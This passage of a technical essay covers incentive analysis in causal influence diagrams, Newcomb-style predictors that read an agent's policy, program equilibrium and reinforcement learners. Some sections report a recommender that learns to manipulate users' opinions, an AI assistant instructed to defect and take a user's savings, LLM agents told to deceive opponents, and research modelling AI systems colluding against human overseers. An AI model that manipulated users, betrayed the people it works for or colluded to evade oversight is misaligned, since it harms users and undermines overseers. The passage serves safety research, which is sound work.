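That analysis is right for a causal agent choosing an act but wrong for a policy-level optimiser, a system that selects whichever rule has the highest expected payoff when installed before the predictor reads it. Such a system's behaviour depends on how the forecast is made. It one-boxes when the predictor's accuracy α is 0.99 but two-boxes when α is 0.5, because two-boxing is then worth $501,000 and one-boxing $500,000.

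Kenton and colleagues propose this kind of adaptation as a test for goal-directed influence. A decision may happen to affect a variable, but they say a system is systematically trying to influence the variable only if it would adapt when the consequences of its behaviour changed. By this standard, the optimiser one-boxes in order to influence the forecast.

The optimiser adapts to α, which determines how strongly the forecast's mechanism, Θ, depends on Π, rather than to Θ itself. Suppose an experimenter fixes Θ at "forecast one-boxing with probability 0.99" for every agent, and the optimiser knows this. It takes both boxes, since its rule now affects only its act. It would do the same if the experimenter fixed Θ at any other value, so changing Θ while holding everything else fixed would reveal no arrow from Θ to Π. To show the optimiser's response to α in the graph, a modeller has to give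 α its own node, with arrows to both Θ and Π.

The influence itself runs along the path

Π → Θ → P → U.

D is not on this path, so no test that starts at D can detect the influence. We can measure it by adapting the definition of an instrumental control incentive to split the effects of a rule rather than those of an act. As before, W(π, ρ) is the expected payoff if the agent acts on π and the predictor has read ρ. We keep the agent acting on the optimal rule and vary only the rule the predictor reads.

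| Accuracy α | Optimal rule | Payoff if the predictor reads "one-box" | Payoff if it reads "two-box" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | One-box | $990,000 | $10,000 | $980,000 |
| 0.5004 | Two-box | $501,400 | $500,600 | $800 |
| 0.5 | Two-box | $501,000 | $501,000 | $0 |

The middle row describes an incentive that doesn't show in the agent's behaviour. The agent would gain $800 if the predictor read a one-boxing rule, but actually adopting that rule would cost it $1,000. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in the standard tests, which show which incentives are possible but can't compare their strengths.

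An agent's rule also determines whether the agent benefits from a higher predictor accuracy α. A committed one-boxer expects $1,000,000 × α, so it prefers a higher α. A committed two-boxer expects $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × α, so it prefers a lower one. Reducing α from 0.99 to 0.5 costs the one-boxer $490,000 and gains the two-boxer the same amount. The diagram D → U ← P has no node for α, so it can't represent either preference.

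### When the tests can be trusted

Kenton and colleagues found the same weakness in an example from *Agent Incentives* that has no predictor of the agent. A recommender system that is rewarded for clicks has an instrumental control incentive for its users' opinions, because the posts it chooses influence opinions, and opinions influence clicks. It might learn to stir up strong emotions because emotional users are easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user. The posts still influence opinions, but no path leads from the user's new opinions to the reward, so the incentive disappears from the diagram.

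Whether it disappears from the system depends on how the designers trained the model. If they fitted it to past clicks, its predictions depend on how people react to posts, so the recommender would learn a different rule if people were easier to sway. The mechanised graph contains the path

mechanism of opinions → mechanism of predicted clicks → Π.

Kenton and colleagues interpret this path as a sign that the recommender influences people in a goal-directed way. The recommender adapts to how its posts change people's opinions, even though its reward never depends on the changed opinions.

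*Agent Incentives* partly anticipates the problem. Everitt and colleagues say the model must predict what the original user would click, excluding the effects of earlier posts. They suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if the system offered it on its own. Kenton and colleagues accept that the proposal probably assumed something like this. They object that the same influence diagram fits the system with or without this assumption, although one version is much safer than the other.

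They conclude that graphical incentive analysis can be trusted only when no arrow enters the mechanism of a non-decision variable. The recommender trained on past clicks violates this condition because an arrow enters the mechanism of predicted clicks. Newcomb's problem violates it because of the policy-reading edge, Π → Θ. The condition always holds in Hammond and colleagues' causal games, because only decision rules in those games can have incoming arrows from other mechanisms.

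A modeller could technically satisfy the condition by calling the predictor an agent, so that Θ becomes a decision rule. But the tests are for a single decision, and they can fail when another agent adapts. Kenton and colleagues show this with the actor-critic method in reinforcement learning. A program called the critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and another, the actor, picks actions that the critic rates highly. The actor's utility is the critic's rating, which doesn't depend on what the action does to the world in that round. According to the test, the actor therefore has no incentive to control the state of the world or the true reward. In practice, the system as a whole tries to control both, because the critic adjusts its ratings to match the rewards.

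Their example of two agents whose choices affect each other's utility shows the problem more simply. To add numbers, suppose each agent chooses "left" or "right". The second agent earns 1 if its choice matches the first agent's, and the first earns 10 if the second chooses left.

The first agent's payoff depends on its rule but not on its act. It gets 10 if it always goes left, because the second agent adapts by also going left, and nothing if it always goes right. The first agent's rule affects the second agent's rule, which affects the second agent's choice and therefore the first agent's utility. With these payoffs, the game is Newcomb's problem with an empty transparent box and a predictor that earns a fee for correct forecasts.

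An agent that takes the other's rule as given would never use this path. It values left and right equally, so it picks one by an arbitrary preference, which may leave it with nothing.

### What seeing the forecast is worth

If the opaque box becomes transparent, the agent can see the forecast before choosing. The value of this information depends on how the agent makes decisions. With a 99% accurate predictor, the average payoffs are as follows.

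| Agent | Opaque box | Transparent box | Value of seeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | $990,000 | $11,000 | −$979,000 |
| Causal | $11,000 | $11,000 | $0 |
| Optimal rule-chooser | $990,000 | $990,010 | $10 |

The evidential agent one-boxes when it can't see the forecast and two-boxes when it can, and the predictor foresees both. The agent loses money by seeing the forecast only because the predictor reads its policy. If someone secretly makes the box transparent after the predictor has read the agent as a one-boxer, the agent finds the box full 99% of the time and always takes both boxes, for an average of $991,000. Seeing the forecast therefore gains it $1,000 when the predictor doesn't know that it will look. When the predictor does know, the forecast changes and the agent loses $980,000, for a net loss of $979,000.

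The standard definition of value of information can't represent this loss. It compares the best policy that uses an observation with the best policy that doesn't, and the result is never negative because an agent can always ignore what it sees. The same idea supports Good's Theorem, which says that it is always rational to gather free, reliable information before a decision. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow argue that this seemingly obvious claim may be false. They propose that an agent should make its act depend on the answer to a question, and that looking first is rational only as a way to do this. In Newcomb's problem, an evidential agent has a reason not to look at the forecast. Once it has seen the forecast, it prefers to take both boxes, so it can't benefit from a policy of ignoring what it sees.

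Whether an evidential agent would realise this in advance depends on what it counts as evidence. Everitt, Leike and Hutter extend evidential decision theory to sequences of choices in two ways. An "action-evidential" agent counts only its next action as evidence about the world, while a "policy-evidential" agent also counts its plans for later actions.

Suppose each agent can look into the opaque box, and initially thinks it is equally likely to be a one-boxer or a two-boxer. Both know that they will take both boxes if they look. The action-evidential agent doesn't treat looking as evidence about what the box contains, so it expects a full box half the time and an average of $501,000 from looking. The policy-evidential agent treats its plan to take both boxes as evidence that the box is empty, so it expects only $11,000 from looking. Both agents decline to look, because they expect $990,000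 from one-boxing without looking. But if the action-evidential agent had initially been almost certain that it was a one-boxer, it would have looked, expecting nearly $991,000. That estimate would have been far too high if the predictor had read the agent's whole rule, including what it does after looking.

An agent that chooses the best rule in advance avoids all this. With a transparent box, it can still follow any rule it could follow with an opaque one, by ignoring the contents. If the predictor makes the same forecasts when the agent does this, the agent can do at least as well as with an opaque box. Seeing the forecast is worth at most $499.50 to this agent, when α is 0.5005 and one-boxing and two-boxing are equally good with an opaque box.

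The argument fails if the predictor changes its method when the agent becomes able to see inside the box. The predictor might leave the box empty for anyone who can look inside, and then the best rule earns only $1,000. Or it might be worse at forecasting responses to a full box. If its accuracy falls to 0.9, the best rule earns $900,100, about $90,000 less than with an opaque box. Everitt, Fox and colleagues similarly note that in games generally, an adversary who knows that an agent is better informed may behave more cautiously, which may leave the agent worse off.

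Policy reading can even make it worthwhile to observe something that affects the outcome only through the agent's decision. In Death in Damascus, Death reads the man's policy and uses it to choose which city to wait in. In a version where the man can't randomise by himself, he can watch a coin toss that Death can't see. The coin affects only his decision. Given where he goes, no open path connects the coin to his survival, so it fails the tests for value of information and for a response incentive. Yet without the coin every rule he could follow is worth 0, and with it he can stay on heads and flee on tails, which is worth 5. Every optimal rule responds to the coin. The policy-reading edge therefore makes the tests for information unreliable, as well as the test for control.

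### What a repaired test would need

For some agents, a simple repair is to draw the rule Π as the decision node and treat the act D as an ordinary variable that depends on it. The standard test then finds the directed path Π → Θ → P → U, which means the agent has an instrumental control incentive for the forecast. Everitt and colleagues already say that a single decision can stand for the choice of a whole policy in a Markov decision process. Because the graph always contains Π → D, this test also finds every path that starts at D.

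The repair can mislead readers about what the agent knows, because the diagram treats a rule as an act. Kenton and colleagues describe an earlier paper on agents whose actions a human may override. That paper's diagram shows the agent's policy as a decision, with an arrow into it from the override. Such an arrow normally means that the agent observes something before acting, but this agent never observes whether the human will override a particular action. It only learns a policy that takes the possibility into account. Using separate nodes for the policy Π and the decision D avoids the confusion.

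Starting at Π is also right only for agents that choose their rule by its effects. Other agents need other tests, so anyone repairing the analysis has to state which decision theory the agent follows. How each theory calculates expected utility suggests which paths to look for. The last three columns of the table show whether such a path reaches the payoff through the forecast. In the "common cause" column, the predictor reads source code that someone later compiles into the agent's rule.

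| Theory | Paths to look for | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Directed, from D | No | No | No |
| Evidential | Open, from D, given what the agent observes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Updateless causal | Directed, from Π | Yes | Yes | No |
| Updateless evidential | Open, from Π, with nothing observed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Functional | Directed, from Π, in a logical-causal model | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the model links the forecast to the agent's algorithm |

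The word "control" applies only loosely to the evidential theories. An evidential agent facing a common cause can't change the forecast, but it behaves as though it could. An overseer needs to know this to predict the agent's behaviour, but not to work out what the agent can actually change.

Incentives also depend on the agent's beliefs, because an agent that doesn't know about the predictor has no reason to adapt to it, even if the policy-reading edge exists. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* includes one node for the decision theory an agent follows and another for the agent's model of the world, which may be wrong. An incentive test could use both nodes, but the paper doesn't offer one.

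Even with these additions, paths from Π would not reveal the problem with the recommender. In that graph, the recommender's rule affects opinions, but opinions don't affect the predicted clicks. The sign of the problem is an arrow between two other mechanisms, from the one for opinions to the one for clicks. To detect the problem, a test would have to check both what the rule affects and which mechanisms it adapts to.

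A test that starts at Π may also find too many incentives. If many people form expectations about an AI system by studying how it behaves, directed paths run from its rule through all of those expectations to its payoff. A yes-or-no test would then find an incentive for nearly everything those people do. Comparing payoffs, as in the table for different values of α, would separate an $800 incentive from a $980,000 one, but it requires numbers, which graphical tests were meant to make unnecessary.

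### Whether anyone has built one

MacDermott and colleagues end their paper by suggesting that mechanised graphs could be used to analyse the incentives of agents with different decision theories. Kenton and colleagues also left a related problem to future work, which is extending incentive analysis to mechanisms that depend on one another. As of late 2026, no published test appears to do either.

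The closest work is *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026), which solves the actor-critic puzzle. It defines when a simple mechanised model is a valid summary of a more detailed one. Roughly, any intervention that both models can represent must lead to the same distribution of outcomes in both. The paper then proves that a model without the critic is a valid summary of the actor-critic system, and that the actor in this model chooses actions to maximise the true reward. The standard test gives the expected answer in this model because the path from action to reward passes through the state of the world.

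This fixes the analysis for one kind of adaptive partner, by treating the critic as part of a larger agent, but it doesn't provide a test for an agent that faces a separate predictor. Jørgensen and colleagues note that other notions of rationality may matter when AI agents interact with copies of themselves or can read each other's parameters. They list different decision theories and a framework better suited to interdependent mechanisms as future work.

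Other extensions leave out the policy-reading edge. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* covers interventions that only some of the agents know about, and shows how one agent can gain an advantage by committing to a policy before the game begins. This covers a policy's influence on another agent that reads it, but the mechanisms of chance variables still have no parents. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe progress on diagrams in which one agent makes several decisions, including a complete test for the value of observing chance variables when the agent remembers enough of its past. They list general tests for several agents as future work.

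Researchers still use the 2021 tests. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (November 2026), a paper on long-lived personal assistants, cites them as the formal account of the incentives a system already has. Its own method is to install an incentive in a running agent and measure whether behaviour changes. Researchers could apply the same method to a predictor by varying its accuracy and checking whether the agent's rule changes.

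*MONA* (2025) uses the test for instrumental control incentives in a safety argument. Its method trains an agent on each action's immediate reward and an overseer's approval of the action, instead of on everything that happens later. The paper proves that the agent has a control incentive for the current state, reward and approval but none for later states and rewards, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner has incentives for all of them. The proof is correct for the diagram, but if the overseer learned what to approve from how earlier episodes turned out, there would be an arrow from the mechanisms of later states to the mechanism of approval, like the one from opinions to predicted clicks in the recommender. Kenton and colleagues' condition would then fail, and the diagram alone would not be enough to rule out that the agent was adapting to what happens later.

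## What changes when the reader has goals of its own?

The predictor in Newcomb's problem is usually a mechanism with a fixed accuracy. But the people, companies and AI systems that might read an agent's policy generally do so to further their own goals, so their payoffs determine whether they read it and how they respond.

### Newcomb's problem as a game

If the predictor earns $1 for each correct forecast and nothing for a wrong one, the problem becomes a causal game, as Hammond and colleagues define it, with two decisions, D and P, and two decision rules, Π and Θ. The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's rule is a best response to the other's. Two-boxing pays the agent $1,000 more than one-boxing whatever Θ is, and the predictor's best response to a two-boxer is to forecast two-boxing. The game therefore has one equilibrium, in which the agent gets $1,000.

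Interventions on the agent lead to quite different results.

| Case | Predictor's forecast | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody intervenes | Two-box | $1,000 |
| Someone secretly makes the agent one-box (sets D) | Two-box | $0 |
| Someone sets the rule to "one-box" and the predictor knows (sets Π) | One-box | $1,000,000 |

In the equilibrium, the agent chooses Π as a best response to Θ. An intervention on Π overrides that choice, so only the predictor responds. Similarly, the job-market lottery sends the worker to university with probability one half regardless of temperament. The worker doesn't follow this rule in any equilibrium, but the firm still has a best response when someone imposes it.

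Conditioning on Π and setting Π therefore give different results. Hammond and colleagues answer a conditional question by collecting every equilibrium consistent with the observation. No equilibrium in this game contains a one-boxing agent, so the expected payoff given that Π is "one-box" is undefined. Updateless CDT sets Π and values one-boxing at $1,000,000, while updateless EDT conditions on Π and can't value one-boxing unless the modeller allows some chance that the agent departs from equilibrium.

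The two-boxing result assumes that the agent takes the predictor's rule as given. If the agent instead works out how the predictor would respond to each rule the agent could adopt, and picks the one with the best result, it will one-box. A modeller can represent this agent by replacing "best response to Θ" with a different rationality relation, under which Π no longer depends on the current value of Θ. Π depends on the predictor's fee, because the fee determines how the predictor responds. If the fee rewarded wrong forecasts, the predictor would forecast one-boxing for a two-boxer, and the agent would two-box and collect $1,001,000.

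### Committing before the reader responds

Game theorists call a game a Stackelberg game if one player, the leader, commits to a strategy and the other, the follower, sees the commitment before responding. An agent whose policy others can read is in the leader's position. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* represents commitment as an intervention on the leader's decision rule and gives an example with these payoffs, the leader's first:

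| | Follower plays L | Follower plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays T | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays B | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

T gives the leader 1 more than B in either column, so without commitment the players play T and L, and the leader gets 2. If the leader commits to B, the follower switches to R and the leader gets 3.

This game is Newcomb's problem with smaller prizes. B corresponds to one-boxing, T to two-boxing, and R to filling the opaque box. The leader always gets 1, plus another 1 for playing T and another 2 if the follower plays R. The follower gets 2 for matching B and 1 for matching T.

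The leader can do better still by randomising. If it plays T with probability p, the follower expects p from L and 2(1 − p) from R, so it prefers R when p is below 2/3. The leader then gets 3 + p, which is 3.5 for a fair coin and approaches 3.67 as p approaches 2/3. At exactly 2/3 the follower is indifferent, and the leader gets 3.67 if the follower plays R but only 1.67 if it plays L, so a best commitment exists only if the follower breaks the tie by playing R.

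Commitment helps only if the follower knows about it. If the leader secretly commits to B, the follower still plays L and the leader gets 1, which is less than it would get without committing. (The paper's text gives this payoff as 2, but its payoff table implies 1.)

A follower may also fail to respond optimally. Suppose it plays its best response with probability α and the other action otherwise. Committing to B earns the leader 1 + 2α and committing to T earns 4 − 2α, so committing to B is better when α is above 0.75. The threshold for Newcomb's problem is 1/2 + b/(2B), where b is the value of the transparent box and B is the value of the opaque box. It is also 0.75 when b = 1 and B = 2. For a leader choosing between these two commitments, an unreliable follower is therefore equivalent to an inaccurate predictor, even though only the follower has goals.

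The reader's goals matter more when the agent considers a policy that the reader has never faced. A predictor that maximises its fee will fill the box for an agent that one-boxes 60% of the time, because forecasting one-boxing will usually be right. A programmed predictor might instead leave the box empty for anyone who randomises. A fee-earning predictor would lose money by following that rule, so the agent would have little reason to believe a threat to follow it. If the rule is built in, however, the agent does best by always one-boxing.

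### Paying to read

A reader with goals may decide that reading a policy isn't worth the effort. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up an amount c of its payoff to simulate the other and then play a best response. The simulation reveals the other player's exact action, including the result of any randomisation, so the simulator resembles a predictor that can see the random seed.

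In the main example, Alice is considering having an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage her $100,000 in savings. If the AI cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split evenly. If Bobble has instructed it to defect, Bobble takes the whole $150,000. Without simulation, Alice declines to use the assistant in every equilibrium, because Bobble would defect too often.

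Bobble then shares some of the AI's source code, which lets Alice pay a programmer $7,000 to run the AI in a sandbox. If she simulates, she hires the AI only if it cooperates. The payoffs are now as follows, in thousands of dollars, with Alice's listed first.

| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Trust without checking | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Walk out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Simulate | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

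If the AI, Bobble, defects with probability q, Alice expects 25(1 − q) − 100q from trusting it and 25(1 − q) − 7 from simulating it. These are equal when q is 0.07. If Bobble defected less often, Alice would stop simulating, and Bobble would then prefer to defect every time. Bobble gets 25 from cooperating and 150t from defecting, where t is the probability that Alice trusts it without simulating. These are equal when t is 1/6.

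In the resulting equilibrium, Alice simulates five times out of six, and the AI defects 7% of the time. Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000. Some defection has to remain, because otherwise Alice would have no reason to pay for the simulation.

Alice simulates five times in six even when simulation gets cheaper, because that rate keeps Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and Bobble's payoffs don't depend on what she pays. Bobble defects less as simulation gets cheaper, and only 1% of the time if it costs $1,000. Above $20,000, this equilibrium disappears because Alice would rather walk out. Even at $7,000 there is also a bad equilibrium, in which Bobble defects at least 72% of the time and Alice walks out because neither trusting nor simulating is worthwhile.

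Kovařík and colleagues prove several general results about such games:

- If simulation is subsidised, so that c is negative, the simulator always simulates. The simulated player is then the leader in a Stackelberg game, although it can commit only to a single action. If c is high enough, nobody simulates and the game is the same as the original.
- The range of costs divides into finitely many intervals. Within each interval, an equilibrium changes in a simple way as c rises: the simulator's strategy stays the same and the simulated player's strategy changes linearly.
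- An equilibrium of the original game survives exactly when c is at least as large as the value to the simulator of knowing the other player's action.
- Suppose the simulated player's best commitment would make both players better off than any equilibrium of the original game. Then, barring certain ties in the payoffs, cheap enough simulation creates an equilibrium that both players prefer to all the original ones.
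- In games without special coincidences among the payoffs, finding all the equilibria under cheap simulation takes time proportional to the size of the payoff table. For games in general, even deciding whether simulation adds an equilibrium at least as good for both players as all the old ones is computationally hard.

The result that both players benefit applies to games in which lack of trust is the only obstacle. In other games, simulation can harm either player or both. It can never help the simulated player in a zero-sum game, and it can hurt the simulator even when it is free and optional. In one example, the simulated player has a dominant action that leads to payoffs of 2 for the simulator and 1 for itself. If the simulated player expects the simulator to read its choice, it can choose its other action, and the simulator's best response then gives the simulator 1 and the simulated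 player 2.

In one example, two people could start a business worth 100 to each of them. One would then keep their profit in an account with a secret password. If the other can cheaply simulate the choice of password, they will steal the money. The account holder foresees this and refuses to start the business, so both miss out on the profit.

All these results assume that the simulated agent can't tell a simulation from the real interaction, and that the code it shares is the code that will run. Kovařík and colleagues warn that the other party may supply fake code or change the code after sharing it. They add that work on Newcomb's problem usually fixes the predictor's behaviour, for instance by assuming that it always simulates and best-responds. That assumption matters in Alice's case, where a reader that predicts perfectly but loses some payoff by simulating still faces an agent that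 sometimes defects.

### When both sides read

If two agents read each other's rules, the graph has arrows in both directions between those rules, Π and Π′. Such a loop may have one solution, several or none. For example, A and B might each choose whether to cooperate, and each can condition its choice on the other's.

| A's rule | B's rule | Consistent outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Copy A | Both cooperate |
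| Copy B | Copy A | Both cooperate, or both defect |
| Copy B | Do the opposite of A | None |

Randomising can restore a solution. If A copies B's probability of cooperating, and B cooperates with probability one minus A's, both must cooperate with probability one half. If the agents instead choose best responses to each other, Nash's theorem guarantees at least one equilibrium in any game with finitely many players and actions, provided the players can randomise.

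When a game has several equilibria, the same causal question can have several answers. In the job-market game, the worker's expected payoff is 5, 4 or 3.5, depending on the equilibrium. Hammond and colleagues therefore report the set of possible answers, or bounds on it, unless something determines which equilibrium the players follow.

### Programs that read programs

In a program game, each player submits a program that reads the other program's source code and then chooses an action. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, a pair of programs where neither player can gain by replacing only their own. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that read each other's source code in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it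 gets 3 and the other gets −1.

Tennenholtz's example, called CliqueBot, cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots cooperate and get 2 each. If one player switches to any other program, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 0, so neither gains by switching.

This is still a Nash equilibrium, in which each player takes the other's program as given, but a program can contain a response to every possible opponent. In the game with the fee-earning predictor, the agent took a fixed forecast as given. If the predictor instead submits a program that runs the agent's code and forecasts the result, the agent's best response is to submit a program that one-boxes, and the predictor collects its fee every time. One-boxing is therefore a program equilibrium. Two-boxing is also one, since the predictor could submit a program that always forecasts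 two-boxing. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that every equilibrium of the original game in which nobody randomises remains an equilibrium of the program game.

CliqueBot is fragile, because a single extra space in the opponent's code makes it defect. A natural improvement is a program that simulates its opponent and copies its action. But when two such programs, A and B, play each other, A runs B, which runs A, and so on, so neither ever produces an action.

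Caspar Oesterheld published a repair in 2019. His program cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program, with its own code as the input, and copies the result. When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations is certain to end, after an average of 1/ε programs, or 20 if ε is 0.05. The last program in the chain cooperates and each earlier one copies it, so both players cooperate. An opponent that always defects gets 3 with probability ε and otherwise nothing, for an average of 0.15 instead of 2.

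Another approach replaces simulation with proof. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Andrew Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two DupocBots cooperate with each other if the maximum length is large enough, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems as circular as two agents simulating each other.

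The result relies on Löb's theorem, by which a formal system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. Here S is the statement "DupocBot cooperates with DupocBot". If a short enough proof of S existed, DupocBot would find it and cooperate, making S true. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length then implies that such a proof exists.

Changing the default action changes the outcome. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Duclaux and colleagues settled an open question by proving that when CupodBot meets DupocBot, CupodBot cooperates and DupocBot defects. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout either program gives the other, and the paper's proof system treats the two words symmetrically, so the programs must take opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

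### How much the programs need to see

Duclaux and colleagues also computed the equilibria among a fixed library of eight programs, including DupocBot and CupodBot. The equilibria fall into three groups, with payoffs of 2, 1.5 and 0 for each player. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players choose DupocBot with probability at least 1/9. The paper then simulated populations in which programs that earn more than average become more common, and every population ended up fully cooperative. (Two of the pairings depend on an unsolved problem about the lengths of proofs. Under the opposite assumption about them, 95.9% of populations did.)

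Real agents rarely see each other's complete code, so the paper also covers the case where each program receives only a probability distribution over its possible opponents. One theorem shows that this information is useless if each player can always change what its program does without changing what the opponent observes. The program equilibria without randomisation then have the same outcomes as those of the original game, so players in the Prisoner's Dilemma defect. Two-boxers say that the agent in Newcomb's problem is in this position, because it can change its rule after the predictor has finished reading.

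When programs have only partial information about their opponent, cooperation appears abruptly as transparency increases. In the experiments, transparency is the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes. The experiments also vary how probable it must be that the opponent is one a program would cooperate with before the program cooperates. When programs require a probability of 0.8 and receive information based on how the opponent behaves, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 is mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium exists and every simulated population reaches it. Programs that require only 0.5 can cooperate at a transparency of 0.14, while programs that require certainty need full transparency.

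The paper uses cooperation between the programs as a model of AI systems colluding against their human overseers. Making the systems more transparent to each other could therefore be dangerous for those overseers.

### Language models that read code

People wrote the programs in most of this research, but language models can now read an opponent's code and write a response. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested how well models understand such code. They asked models whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time, and 84.2% of the time after the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings.

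Suppose an agent in Duclaux and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma faces an opponent that cooperates exactly when it forecasts that the agent will cooperate. If the forecasts are equally accurate for cooperators and defectors, cooperating is the agent's best policy once accuracy exceeds two thirds. The models score well above this, but the benchmark tests an easier task, which is to predict behaviour towards an unconditional cooperator rather than towards a program that itself reads its opponent's code.

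Other work has language models write the response. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) gives a model the source code of an opponent's policy and has it write and repeatedly refine a program that does well against that policy. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) uses a similar step to replace reinforcement learning in an algorithm that builds up a collection of strategies. Its prompt contains the opponents' code, a summary of their behaviour, or both. In both papers the model acts as a follower, and the program it writes depends on what it reads. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the best response to a program that always cooperates is to defect, but the best response to CliqueBot is to submit CliqueBot.

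Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had pairs of agents, both running the model Kimi K2, play each other over ten "meta-rounds". In each meta-round, the agents saw each other's previous programs and wrote new ones. The new programs then played ten rounds of a game, in which they could read each other's current code. Some agents had instructions only to maximise their payoff, others had to do so without deception or exploitation, and a third type could deceive the opponent where this helped. The researchers ran each pairing ten times, both in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in the Coin Game, where players on a grid can collect their own coins or take the opponent's, which lowers the opponent's payoff.

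All three types generally scored highest against the cooperative agents. The other types exploited the cooperative agents only moderately, and the deceptive agents didn't score much higher than their opponents. When the researchers simulated competition between the types, pure payoff maximisers took over in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type.

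The programs read each other's code most in the first meta-round and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler, settling on variants of tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Such a program can sustain cooperation without access to the opponent's code. The language models that wrote the programs kept responding to what they read between meta-rounds, so most of the policy reading had moved to them. A second model, acting as judge, classified only 9.9% of the later strategies as unrelated to the opponent's previous program.

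## What do learning systems do when their environment reads their policy?

Decision theorists assume that an agent knows how its situation works, but a reinforcement learner has to discover this from rewards. When a predictor reads the learner's policy, those rewards shift as the policy changes. Whether the learner ends up with the best policy depends largely on whether it compares single actions or whole policies.

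### Why a value-based learner two-boxes

Many reinforcement learning programs keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the reward from taking action a in state s. They adjust the estimate after each reward and mostly take the action with the highest estimate, but they also explore. An ε-greedy agent takes the best-looking action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise tries another. A softmax agent takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/β), where β is the temperature. The agent chooses almost at random when β is high and takes the best-looking action more often as β falls.

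Let q_π(a | s) be the true expected reward from taking a in s if the agent follows the policy π. Bell and colleagues call a policy strongly ratifiable if it takes only actions with the highest value under that same policy:

π(a | s) > 0 only if q_π(a | s) ≥ q_π(b | s) for every action b.

The term comes from ratificationism, a view in philosophy on which a decision is rational only if the acts it selects are best given that decision. Philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires this. Bell and colleagues prove that value-based learners are stuck with it anyway. Their theorem makes two assumptions about the learner:

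- The probability that it takes an action whose estimate is at or near the highest approaches 1.
- If its policy settles on π, its estimates settle on the true values q_π.

If such a learner's policy converges, the policy it converges to is strongly ratifiable in every state that the learner keeps visiting.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the learner settles on a policy that takes action a 10% of the time, although action b would earn 2 more under that policy. The estimates approach the true values, so from some point on the estimate for b exceeds the estimate for a by at least 1. The probability of taking a must then shrink towards zero, which contradicts the assumption that it settles at 10%. Bell and colleagues show that three standard ways of updating the estimates, Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA, satisfy the second assumption if the environment is continuous, the learning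 rates are suitable and the agent never stops exploring.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that one-boxes with probability p earns 10p from one-boxing and 10p + 5 from two-boxing. Always two-boxing is therefore the only strongly ratifiable policy. A learner that starts out one-boxing nearly every time earns almost 10 when it one-boxes and almost 15 when it occasionally two-boxes, so it two-boxes more often. Because the predictor reads the learner's policy, both actions then earn less. Two-boxing still earns 5 more than one-boxing at every stage, so the learner keeps shifting towards it and ends up earning 5 per round instead of 10.

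This result requires the learner to keep exploring. If it can stop trying some actions, Bell and colleagues can prove only that the actions it still takes are equally good. Every deterministic policy meets this weaker condition, including one-boxing, so a learner that gives up on two-boxing early could keep one-boxing forever.

A continuous environment always has at least one strongly ratifiable policy, and it may have several. Suppose an agent and an opponent who follows the same policy each choose a or b. Both earn 2 if they match on a, 1 if they match on b, and nothing otherwise. The ratifiable policies are always choosing a, always choosing b, and choosing a with probability 1/3. In symmetric games of this kind, a policy is ratifiable exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to follow it. So if a value-based learner converges in a Prisoner's Dilemma against its twin, it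 converges to defection.

### When learning never settles

Some learners never converge. In Death in Damascus, the best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to toss a fair coin, which is worth 5. An ε-greedy agent can't adopt this policy because the agent strongly favours one city at any moment. Death reads the agent's policy and waits in that city. With ε at 0.01, the agent earns about 0.2 per round, even if it visits the two cities equally often in the long run.

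A softmax agent can mix its actions by keeping its estimates close together. Bell and colleagues tested one on the asymmetric version, where the best policy, also the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. They set the temperature in round n to n^(−k), so a larger k meant faster cooling. Each run lasted 5,000 rounds and counted as successful if the agent's final estimate for going to Aleppo was at least 5.5. They did 20,000 runs for most values of k, and 510,000 for each value they tried between 0.5 and 0.55. The agent converged reliably when it cooled slowly enough, and the success rate plotted against k had a kink at k = 0.5.

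Slow cooling doesn't always help. Bell and colleagues constructed a "Repellor Problem" with three actions, in which action i has the expected reward

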